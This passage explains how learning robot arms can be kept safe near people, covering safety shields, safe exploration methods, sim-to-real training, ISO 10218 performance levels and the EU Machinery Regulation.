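The proofs depend on assumptions about the sensors, the person and the arm. The program needs upper bounds on the error and delay in its measurements. In the SARA shield experiments, a motion-tracking system located the person. If the system's error exceeds the assumed bound, the person may be outside the calculated reachable set, and the check can approve a dangerous movement.

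In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced motion tracking with cameras. Their program predicts where each of a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a sphere around each prediction. It sizes the spheres by *conformal prediction*, which compares predictions with recordings not used in training and enlarges the spheres until they contain the true position 99.99% of the time. On new recordings, the spheres missed the true position about 0.016% of the time, slightly more than the intended 0.01%.

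The typical sphere was 7.6 times smaller by volume than one that assumes a person might move at 2 metres per second in any direction, which lets the arm work closer to people. To estimate the danger from failed predictions, the researchers replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm and found dangerous contact in four cases. From this, they calculated with 99.999% confidence that there would be fewer than 9.5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours.

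That figure applies only under the conditions of the test. The simulated person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, while the worker at the bench might be there almost constantly. If the risk grew in proportion to that time, the bound would be about 26 times higher, or one dangerous failure in roughly 40,000 hours. All the test movements came from one person, and the researchers removed any data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present and has no backup if its hardware fails.

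In tests with a real Franka arm and a depth camera, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. The camera system took about 66 milliseconds to process an image and make a prediction on a powerful desktop computer, and the team has not yet guaranteed that it will always finish in time.

Another safeguard, *X-Safe* (2026), offers probabilistic guarantees that can transfer between robot arms, and it slows the arms less than earlier methods do. It is designed for surroundings that hardly move, so it does not handle a worker reaching across a bench.

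The assumed limit on human speed is another weak point. The 2022 shield used a maximum of 2 metres per second and SARA shield used 1.6, both taken from the same safety standard. Over 0.3 seconds, that difference amounts to 12 centimetres. A hand moving at 3 metres per second would travel 90 centimetres in that time, almost twice the 48 centimetres that SARA shield allows for. Engineers can raise the limit, but the arm will then stop or slow down more often.

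SARA shield also assumes that nobody moves into harmful contact. Its energy calculation includes the arm's speed but not the person's. Suppose an arm with a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms moves at 0.48 metres per second, just within the 0.49-joule limit for a hand. If the worker's hand moves towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the collision model gives 1.1 joules, more than twice the limit. Even if the arm were still, the hand would absorb about 0.67 joules.

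People sometimes move involuntarily, as Kirschner and colleagues found when their robot arm startled people at a tablet. A worker who flinches towards the arm could violate SARA shield's assumption without being careless. The version that stops before contact is less affected, because the arm adds none of its own energy to the collision.

The shield also needs an accurate description of the arm and its surroundings. Engineers have to specify every fixed object that could trap someone, so a heavy box that a worker leaves on the bench could create a danger the shield cannot detect. They also have to specify the sharpest shape on the gripper. If the arm picks up a piece of cut metal, the limits for a blunt gripper no longer apply.

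A full stop is not always safe. A factory robot arm that stops while holding a hot soldering iron can still burn someone. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff met a harmless version of this problem in a navigation task in which a robot had to press the correct button. The correct button could become a wrong one when the robot touched it, so stopping there still broke the rules, and the researchers had to leave buttons out of the shield.

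Stopping can also leave a person trapped. SARA shield limits the force of the initial impact and relies on another system to handle sustained clamping. The force limit for sustained pressure on a hand is only about half the limit for the initial impact, so an arm that stopped and held its position could keep pressing too hard. In the force tests, a sensor at the end of the arm detected contact. It might not detect a hand trapped further up the arm, so engineers would need a way to detect contact along the arm's whole length and release the person.

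## Exploring in simulation or outward from behaviour known to be safe

A shield protects the worker while the arm explores beside them. Engineers can also have the arm do most of its exploring before it works near people, so that it has less to learn once it does.

### Training with varied physics

A simulated arm can hit a wall thousands of times without damaging anything. After training, engineers copy the network's weights to the real robot. But training fits the policy to the simulator, including its errors. If simulated parts slide more easily than real ones, the real arm may push too gently to move them. Liu and colleagues' air hockey arm at first lost most of its skill when it moved from simulation to a real table.

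*Domain randomisation* makes the policy less dependent on one version of the physics. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of values ξ, such as the friction of the table, the mass of the part and the delay in the sensors, from ranges that the engineers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return over all of them:

maximise E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

A policy that can push parts at every friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.9 should cope with a real table whose coefficient is 0.55, even if nobody has measured that value. Wider ranges cover more real tables, but they tend to make the policy slower or more cautious. A policy can also do well on average but badly on a rare combination, such as a heavy part in a slippery gripper.

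Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real Franka arm without further training. The arm had to push a peg through a narrow maze by touch alone, much as a robot might lay cable inside a wall. At each step, the policy chose a movement of up to 3 centimetres along each of two axes, and also how stiffly the arm should hold its course. *Stiffness*, K, works like the strength of a spring. An arm that a wall stops at a distance x from its target presses with a steady force of

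F = Kx

The policy could set the stiffness K anywhere from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. At 3 centimetres from the target, the arm would press with 9 newtons at the lowest setting and 30 at the highest. In simulation, an arm with K fixed at 300 exceeded the force limit least often, but it got stuck behind the heavy balls that blocked part of the maze. The policy that could vary K learned to raise it when the arm had to push them.

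A safety critic estimated the risk of each action, and a separate recovery policy took over when the risk was too high. The final policy completed all 100 simulated tests without exceeding the force limit. On the real arm, it succeeded in four of five trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. The researchers attributed the failure to differences between simulated and real physics and to the simulator's imprecise force sensing. After they retrained the policy with noise added to its simulated observations, it succeeded in all six trials.

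The policy's ability to limit force transferred to new conditions better than its ability to complete the task. It coped with a longer maze, with piles of bolts instead of balls, and with pegs from 1 to 4 centimetres wide. In a maze of a different shape it never found the exit, but it stayed within the force limit. The limit may have held there because the critic received only force and torque readings. Zhang and colleagues had withheld the peg's position so that the critic could not memorise where the walls were.

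*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a successor that runs the critic throughout each movement instead of once at the start, because a movement that looked safe can become dangerous halfway through. Over 500 simulated training episodes, the arm exceeded 30 newtons in an average of 166, compared with 271 for the older method, and it reached the exit 82 times instead of 11. After longer training, the best policy completed ten consecutive runs on a real arm without exceeding the limit, even when someone pushed the arm with a stick. Ten runs are too few to rule out a violation rate of up to about 26%. The violations during training harmed nobody because they all happened in simulation.

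### Why simulated people are the weakest part

Neither simulator contained a person. A person is harder to simulate than friction, which engineers can measure and then vary over a range around the measured value. A worker's next movement depends on what the arm has just done, what the worker expects it to do and how long they have been working near it.

Recordings of real people, like those in Thumm and colleagues' experiments, capture natural movement but not these reactions. If simulated people do react, the policy can learn to exploit their reactions. Suppose the simulated worker always pulls back when the arm comes within 20 centimetres. Driving straight at the worker then clears the path to the tray, so training rewards it. A real worker who is holding a screw in place may not pull back, and the arm may hit them. Errors in simulated friction are less dangerous, since they will probably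 make the arm drop or misplace a part.

### Growing a safe region

Another approach is to explore on the real machine, but only a little beyond what is already known to be safe. The program needs a statistical model that predicts the danger of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. Researchers often use a *Gaussian process*, which bases its predictions on similar settings and becomes less certain further from the data. For a setting x with predicted danger μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the upper and lower bounds are

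u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x) and l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

where β sets the level of caution. The robot may try a setting if its upper bound is within the limit. If even the lower bound is over the limit, the program rules the setting out. Anything between the two has to wait for more data.

Suppose the engineers want to find out how fast the arm at the workbench can move where it might trap a hand. They use a force-measuring device in place of the hand and set the limit at 140 newtons, the specification's value for sustained pressure. They have already tested speeds up to 0.15 metres per second, and β is 2. In one more test, the arm moves at 0.20 metres per second and hits the device, which measures 115 newtons. The table gives invented but plausible bounds before and after this test.

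| Speed | Bounds before the test | Decision | Bounds after the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 77–93 N | Allowed | 78–92 N | Allowed |
| 0.20 m/s | 89–137 N | Allowed | 107–123 N | Allowed |
| 0.22 m/s | 92–156 N | Wait | 114–138 N | Allowed |
| 0.25 m/s | 97–185 N | Wait | 119–167 N | Wait |
| 0.35 m/s | 142–254 N | Ruled out | 151–247 N | Ruled out |

The test allows a speed of 0.22 metres per second in the next round. The steps get smaller as the arm approaches the limit, because there is less margin for uncertainty.

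An upper bound can still be wrong. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the test at 0.20 metres per second had about a 1.2% chance of exceeding 140 newtons. Over 100 independent tests with the same risk, the chance of exceeding it at least once would be about 70%. The theoretical remedy is to choose β so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability, but researchers often use a fixed value.

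The arm may also miss the setting it was aiming for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for robots that slip or drift at random. Before the robot moves to a new state, the program checks that every state it might end up in is safe, and that the robot could return from there to the region already known to be safe, however it slips on the way. The method assumes that the robot starts somewhere safe, that the engineers know how random its movements are, and that danger changes gradually from one state to the next.

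The researchers compared it with GoOSE, a 2019 method that ignores random slips. In the first two tests, a simulated vehicle had to cross ground with hidden hazards. In the last test, a simulated arm had to push its way past containers that looked identical but differed in weight, without tipping any by more than 18 degrees.

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
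| Vehicle on a grid | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| Vehicle on a grid | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Vehicle, continuous positions | GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Vehicle, continuous positions | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Vehicle, continuous positions | The same, with β relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Arm among containers | GoOSE, with β relaxed | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| Arm among containers | Safe Stochastic Explorer, with β relaxed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
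| Arm among containers | The same, assuming more randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

The perfect result came from the grid, where the program can check every point where the robot might land. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues dropped the requirement that the robot can always get back, because it was too demanding to compute.

The program lowers β by 1% whenever it runs out of settings to try, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, assuming a bell curve, the true danger would exceed the upper bound about 7% of the time. This is a reasonable trade when the worst outcome is a spilled container, but near a person, lowering β would increase the risk only because the program had run out of settings.

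The team also ran the method on a real Franka arm, which had to push past crisp cans weighted with rocks and foam. The arm reached the other side in both layouts tested without tipping a can too far. A simple comparison program that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

This method suits the cans because they tilt gradually, so the arm can measure a tilt of 5 degrees and stop before it reaches 18. Force on a test device also rises gradually with speed. But an arm that has crossed the bench safely a hundred times gets no such warning before the worker reaches into its path. The model would have to include the worker's position and movement, and the computation it needs already grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

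### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts with a whole policy instead of a set of safe settings. The policy must be safe but can be slow and clumsy, and engineers can train it in a simulator or on recorded data. The method, called SOOPER, lets a new policy explore while keeping the cautious one as a backup.

Before each action a, the program adds up the cost so far, C, and a pessimistic estimate, Q(s, a), of the cost still to come if the robot takes that action in state s and the cautious policy then takes over. The new policy may act only if

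C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

where d is the cost budget for the episode and γᵗ discounts later costs. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 6, and discounting is negligible. An action with an estimate of 3 can go ahead, but one with an estimate of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever several learned models disagree about what will happen next, which keeps the robot careful in unfamiliar situations.

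The new policy practises riskier behaviour inside the learned models. Each simulated attempt ends when the cautious policy would have had to intervene, and the learner is credited with a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected. This gives the new policy an incentive to find routes that don't need intervention, which learners trained with an ordinary safety filter often lack.

Wendl and colleagues, who developed SOOPER, proved that with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode from the first onward. In five simulated tasks, they trained the cautious policy with incorrect physics, then let SOOPER continue learning with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout all five tasks and performed at least as well as any rival method that also did so. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions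 a second, to reach a point behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the reward roughly doubled and the car always met its safety constraint.

This is among the best evidence that a real machine can improve by exploring without a dangerous early phase. The guarantee is still a risk budget, so it does not rule out any particular collision. The researchers left guarantees for individual states to future work. The proof also requires the cautious policy to be safe in every version of the world that the initial data allow, and each version follows fixed rules. A worker who moves differently after a near miss would not meet that condition, as the tyres did.

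### Starting from demonstrations or a pretrained model

A policy that can already do most of a task needs less exploration. Engineers can get one by recording people operating the robot and training a network to copy their actions. They can also start from a vision-language-action model already trained on many tasks.

Imitation alone often doesn't make a robot reliable. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot model trained by imitation succeeded in 43.4% of attempts, averaged over four real tasks. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, raised this to 75.1%. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes a common sequence in which a model imitates a few demonstrations, learns a critic from recorded data, and then practises on the robot while a person intervenes.

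The last stage can be short. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached 100% success on three real tasks within 101 minutes of supervised practice, partly by turning people's corrections into spoken-style instructions for the model to learn from. On longer tasks, the success rate was 50% over 12 consecutive operations. If that means the robot completed all 12 in half its attempts, it succeeded at each operation about 94% of the time.

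*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success rates on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human interventions made learning a further 50% more efficient. If each episode took 20 seconds, 200 episodes would take a little over an hour, compared with about 28 hours for the million steps of the TD3 experiments.

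*BEE* (2026), which calls free exploration "far too costly on real robots", uses human corrections to decide where the robot may vary its actions. It predicts how a person would correct each proposed action and how consistent those corrections would be. If supervisors always raise the gripper by the same amount but shift it sideways by different amounts, the policy must stay close to the predicted height but can vary more sideways. Average success across three real tasks and one simulated task was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods, and people intervened least often with BEE on all three real tasks. Because the constraints come from corrections to the task, the arm would not learn to avoid a worker unless supervisors had corrected it for that.

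Corrections can also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) points out that a humanoid is difficult to take over because the operator has to control its whole body and hands at once. The corrections may therefore be hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and a robot that copies them will learn the same faults. ROVE instead learns to estimate which parts of the mixed data led to progress.

Supervision keeps people safe only if the supervisor is out of the robot's reach too. A supervisor with a remote controller can stand behind a fence, but one who guides the arm by hand has to stand next to a robot whose policy is still changing. A supervisor also can't react within the few milliseconds before the force of a blow peaks.

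For some choices, a pretrained model can replace trial and error. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) criticises reinforcement learning of variable stiffness for its "risky exploration" and uses a vision-language model to guide the stiffness setting instead. In the related *OmniVIC*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the model five similar past successes, with their forces, speeds and stiffness settings, and use it to choose values for the current step. The robot still has to collect those successes. The program stores a trial only if the force stayed below a limit, so the robot may exceed that limit in the trials the program discards.

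Pretrained models are improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable robot model so far. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), humanoids sorted metal brackets with a 96% success rate on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using this model and a second one that tracked the workflow. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials.

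Progress varies between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, but that sweeping rubbish into a dustpan reached only 52%. A company that needs a robot to sweep would still have a reason to train it further on site. Success rates are also a poor guide to danger, because a failed attempt could mean leaving a bracket in its bin or swinging an arm into someone.

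### The first meeting with real people

Some researchers include a person in their tests. In *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Franka arm handed a stationery organiser to someone seated at a table. The arm started from a smooth ten-second reach and adapted its path and stiffness to avoid an obstacle. But the researchers had fixed the handover point and supplied the obstacle's rough position in advance. It is much harder to prepare for a worker who is busy with something else and may reach across at any moment.

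Many policies trained by these methods will not have run near a real person before that worker. If the engineers froze the policy when the arm arrived, it would stop exploring, but it could still make mistakes in situations its training did not cover, and it could not adapt to a worker who reaches across more often than the simulated one did.

Engineers could record each shift of a robot arm working beside a person, retrain its policy overnight in a simulator and install the new version in the morning. The arm would never add random noise to its actions while the worker was present. But the new policy would choose some actions that the old one would not have, so its first shift would still be a trial with the worker in reach. If an update raised the collision rate to 1 in 1,000 attempts, a morning test of 100 attempts would show no collisions about 90% of the time.

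No one has yet found a way to finish this learning before the robot meets people, because the missing data are about how particular people respond to that robot. If the arm keeps learning at the bench, it needs protection, such as a shield, that works even when its predictions about the worker are wrong.

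## What standards and law require of a robot that learns

A company that lets the arm at the workbench keep learning also has to satisfy safety standards and, in Europe, machinery law. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but engineers usually show that a robot is safe by following one. The main standard for robot arms is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished installation.

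### Assessing the whole application

ISO (2025) revised part 2 to focus on the *application*, which includes the arm, gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. The company that installs the arm has to assess the risks of all of these together, including contact between moving parts and people. It then reduces the risks through design, barriers or *safety functions*, such as a speed monitor that stops the arm when it moves too fast. It also has to check that these measures work and give the user instructions for safe use.

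Assessing the robot alone would not be enough, because the maker of an arm cannot know what it will hold or where people will stand. ISO's introduction compares handling a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with handling a large, harmless box of paper tissues, and the same arm could do both jobs. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be tested and approved as collaborative.

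The standard now includes the rules for collaborative robots that were formerly in ISO/TS 15066. They cover speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which a person steers the arm directly. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with the annex on separation distances, but the annex on contact limits is only guidance.

The standard has no heading about learning, but the task program is part of the application, so retraining the policy changes something the engineers have already assessed. How much they have to recheck depends on what the assessment relied on. If it relied on a monitored speed limit that is safe for any movement, the robot still cannot exceed that limit under the new policy. But the engineers have to measure again if they relied on force measurements at the few points where the old path came close to the worker's hand.

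### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 defines *performance levels* (PLs) for the reliability of a safety function, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves people unprotected, for example when a speed monitor no longer detects that the arm is moving too fast.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level (PL) d for safety functions. The new edition sets a default for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee. Designers can depart from the default if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The table gives examples and shows how long a machine would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate each level with 95% confidence by testing alone.

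| Level | Less than one dangerous failure per | Failure-free running needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | 3.4 years | |
| b | 100,000 hours | 34 years | Usual level for very weak robots |
| c | 333,000 hours | 114 years | Emergency stop |
| d | 1 million hours | 342 years | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10 million hours | 3,420 years | |

The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop, probably because it is a backup that a person has to activate. A protective stop works automatically, for instance when a sensor detects someone too close to the arm.

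Part 1 now puts "very weak robots", those that pose no significant hazard, in a new category called Class 1. All other robots, which should be the vast majority, are in Class 2. A light arm in Class 1 has simpler control requirements, but the installer still has to assess what the arm carries.

IBF Solutions describes the annex that lists the default levels as guidance, but ISO's table of contents marks the annex on performance requirements as mandatory. A designer should go by ISO's marking and treat the annex as mandatory.

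### Why a limiter is easier to certify than a policy

Because a 342-year test is impractical, engineers calculate a safety function's reliability from the failure rates of its components, the number of backup channels and how well the system detects faults. This works for relays and sensors, whose failure rates manufacturers can measure.

A learned policy can endanger someone even when the processor, motors and other components all work correctly, for example by computing an action that steers the arm into a worker's hand. A component failure rate does not capture this kind of error. Engineers also cannot check a network's weights line by line against a specification, as they can with a short program, and each learning update can change how the network behaves.

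A separate limiter avoids most of these problems. Suppose a safety controller reads the arm's joints through two independent sets of sensors and calculates the gripper's speed from each. If either speed exceeds 0.25 metres per second, or the two disagree, the controller stops the arm. Engineers can specify this function in a sentence and test it by deliberately introducing faults, and it stays the same however often the policy changes. The standard's reduced-speed function uses the same limit and has a default of performance level d (PL d).

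Certification shows that the limiter enforces 0.25 metres per second, but not that this speed is safe for the task. Sharp metal in the gripper could still cut a trapped hand at that speed.

Limiters that respond to people are harder to certify because they have to detect people, often with a neural network. Thumm, Frei and colleagues tested a camera system whose failure rate, at its estimated upper bound, would be just inside the range for PL d. If the worker were in the arm's path almost constantly, it would be only in the range for PL a. This comparison favors the system because the estimate leaves out hardware failures. A shield that relies on such a system to locate people would have the same weakness.

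### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and explicitly covers machines that learn.

Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" that the machine or its operators generate, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase", if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a robot arm may not learn to raise its speed limit to earn more reward.

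A second passage repeats the ban without mentioning safety functions. A policy is arguably a set of rules that the machine generates, so this passage could cover ordinary learning updates too. But it bans only changes that could be hazardous, so the policy can change freely if an independent limiter keeps every possible movement safe. Without such a limiter, almost any update could break the rule.

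The Regulation has further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
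- The risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, as part of the intended evolution of its behaviour.

Where relevant, the machine should also tell operators "what it is going to do and why". This would be difficult for an arm that adds random noise ten times a second, because the program draws the noise for each movement just before the arm makes it. The arm could still announce that it is exploring and show the boundary of the space it might enter.

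The text does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that the term probably also covers models that stop learning before they go on sale, because their behaviour came from training. However, the phrase "intended evolution" more naturally describes machines that change after sale. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a manufacturer cannot safely assume that freezing a policy exempts it from these rules.

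Whether a learning robot needs third-party assessment depends on what its learned component does. The European Parliament's summary of the law lists six categories of product that need it, including self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. A neural network that detects a worker's hand and triggers a stop could therefore need third-party assessment. A policy that only moves parts, while a conventional limiter protects the worker, would not fall into this category.

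The European Union also regulates changes made to a machine after sale. A change to hardware or software is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine needs certain extra protection as a result, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Nightly retraining that the manufacturer planned for would not count. Retraining might count if a factory's own engineers did it to give the arm a faster task and then had to connect a light curtain to its safety controller. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

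The law exempts machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The exemption may cover some experiments with learning robots, but it does not clearly cover an ordinary factory arm that a laboratory has bought.

Manufacturers cannot yet rely on ISO 10218 alone to show that a robot complies with the new law. The EU recognised the 2025 edition on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But IBF Solutions explains that this recognition is under the old directive, which expires in January 2027.

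### How the AI Act now applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. A learned safety component in a robot could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI made the Machinery Regulation the main law for such systems, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

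*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which requires the European Commission to add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules on AI.

The change was contentious and came late in the negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards. It spares manufacturers a duplicate assessment, but EUROGIP warns that its effect will depend on what the European Commission writes. For up to 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply to learned safety components without these detailed AI requirements.

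### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power to a fixed arm normally makes it safer, because its brakes hold it still, but a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over if its power is cut.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, that had its safety controller outside the robot. Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. The company later put a separate safety controller on board, which could intervene if the main software made a bad decision. It also added a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off.

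Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, the successor to its earlier Digit robots, in September 2026 (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, but the company says Digit 5 can work near people without them (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). The robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027, and that FORT Robotics is supplying a handheld stop control and systems that give the robot information about its surroundings beyond what its own sensors detect.

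Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to company figures reported in 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, over 600 times the 1.6-joule limit for a blunt blow to the chest. Only part of that energy would reach a person, but even 1% would be about six times the limit. The robot could also fall and hit someone almost 2 metres away without taking a step, so the distance it keeps from people has to allow for its height.

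Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in operation, according to Claims Journal. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would show only that the rate of such failures was probably below one in about 22,000 hours. That is enough evidence for PL a but far too little for PL d. The hours also come from earlier models. None of these claims concerns a robot that explores while people are nearby.

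No finished standard covers the danger of a robot falling. ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards from robots moving around, as well as places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A dedicated standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers the robots, and a later part will cover their installation. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gave an expected timeline of three to four years for the standard. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

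The European Union's Machinery Regulation will also cover balancing robots when it takes effect in January 2027, but some of its rules are hard for them to meet. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall and to remain safe if their power fails. An emergency stop has to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where current technology cannot meet a requirement, manufacturers have to come as close as they can.

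Balancing also makes it harder to separate the learned policy from the limiter. A limiter can stop a fixed arm without help from the policy, but if a humanoid's policy also keeps it upright, the limiter needs its own reliable way to bring the robot down, such as a tested routine for sitting.

### Whether the rules suit a robot that learns

The rules arguably already suit learning robots. They restrict speed, force, distance and where the robot may move, but they do not prescribe how it chooses its actions. The Machinery Regulation also provides for a learning phase. An engineer can certify the limiter once, then let the policy change within the limits it enforces.

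The opposing argument is that the rules assume a fixed task. ISO's definition of an application includes a particular task program and workpieces, and the Regulation refers to a "defined task". An arm that learns to pick up a new object, or to hold a familiar one with its sharp edge outwards, could make the original assessment wrong without exceeding any programmed limit.

Which argument is stronger depends on the safety mode. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm stops before anyone can reach it, so the details of the task matter less, though engineers still have to account for the arm's stopping distance and anything it might drop or throw. With power and force limiting, the safe speed depends on the shape of the object, the arm's posture and whether it could trap a hand, all of which learning can change.

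Engineers can assess the worst case in advance. They list every object the arm may hold, assume that the object's sharpest edge faces the worker, and set a speed limit that is safe anywhere in the permitted space. The arm can then learn new movements without a new assessment, but it may have to move at a tenth of a metre per second wherever it could trap a hand.
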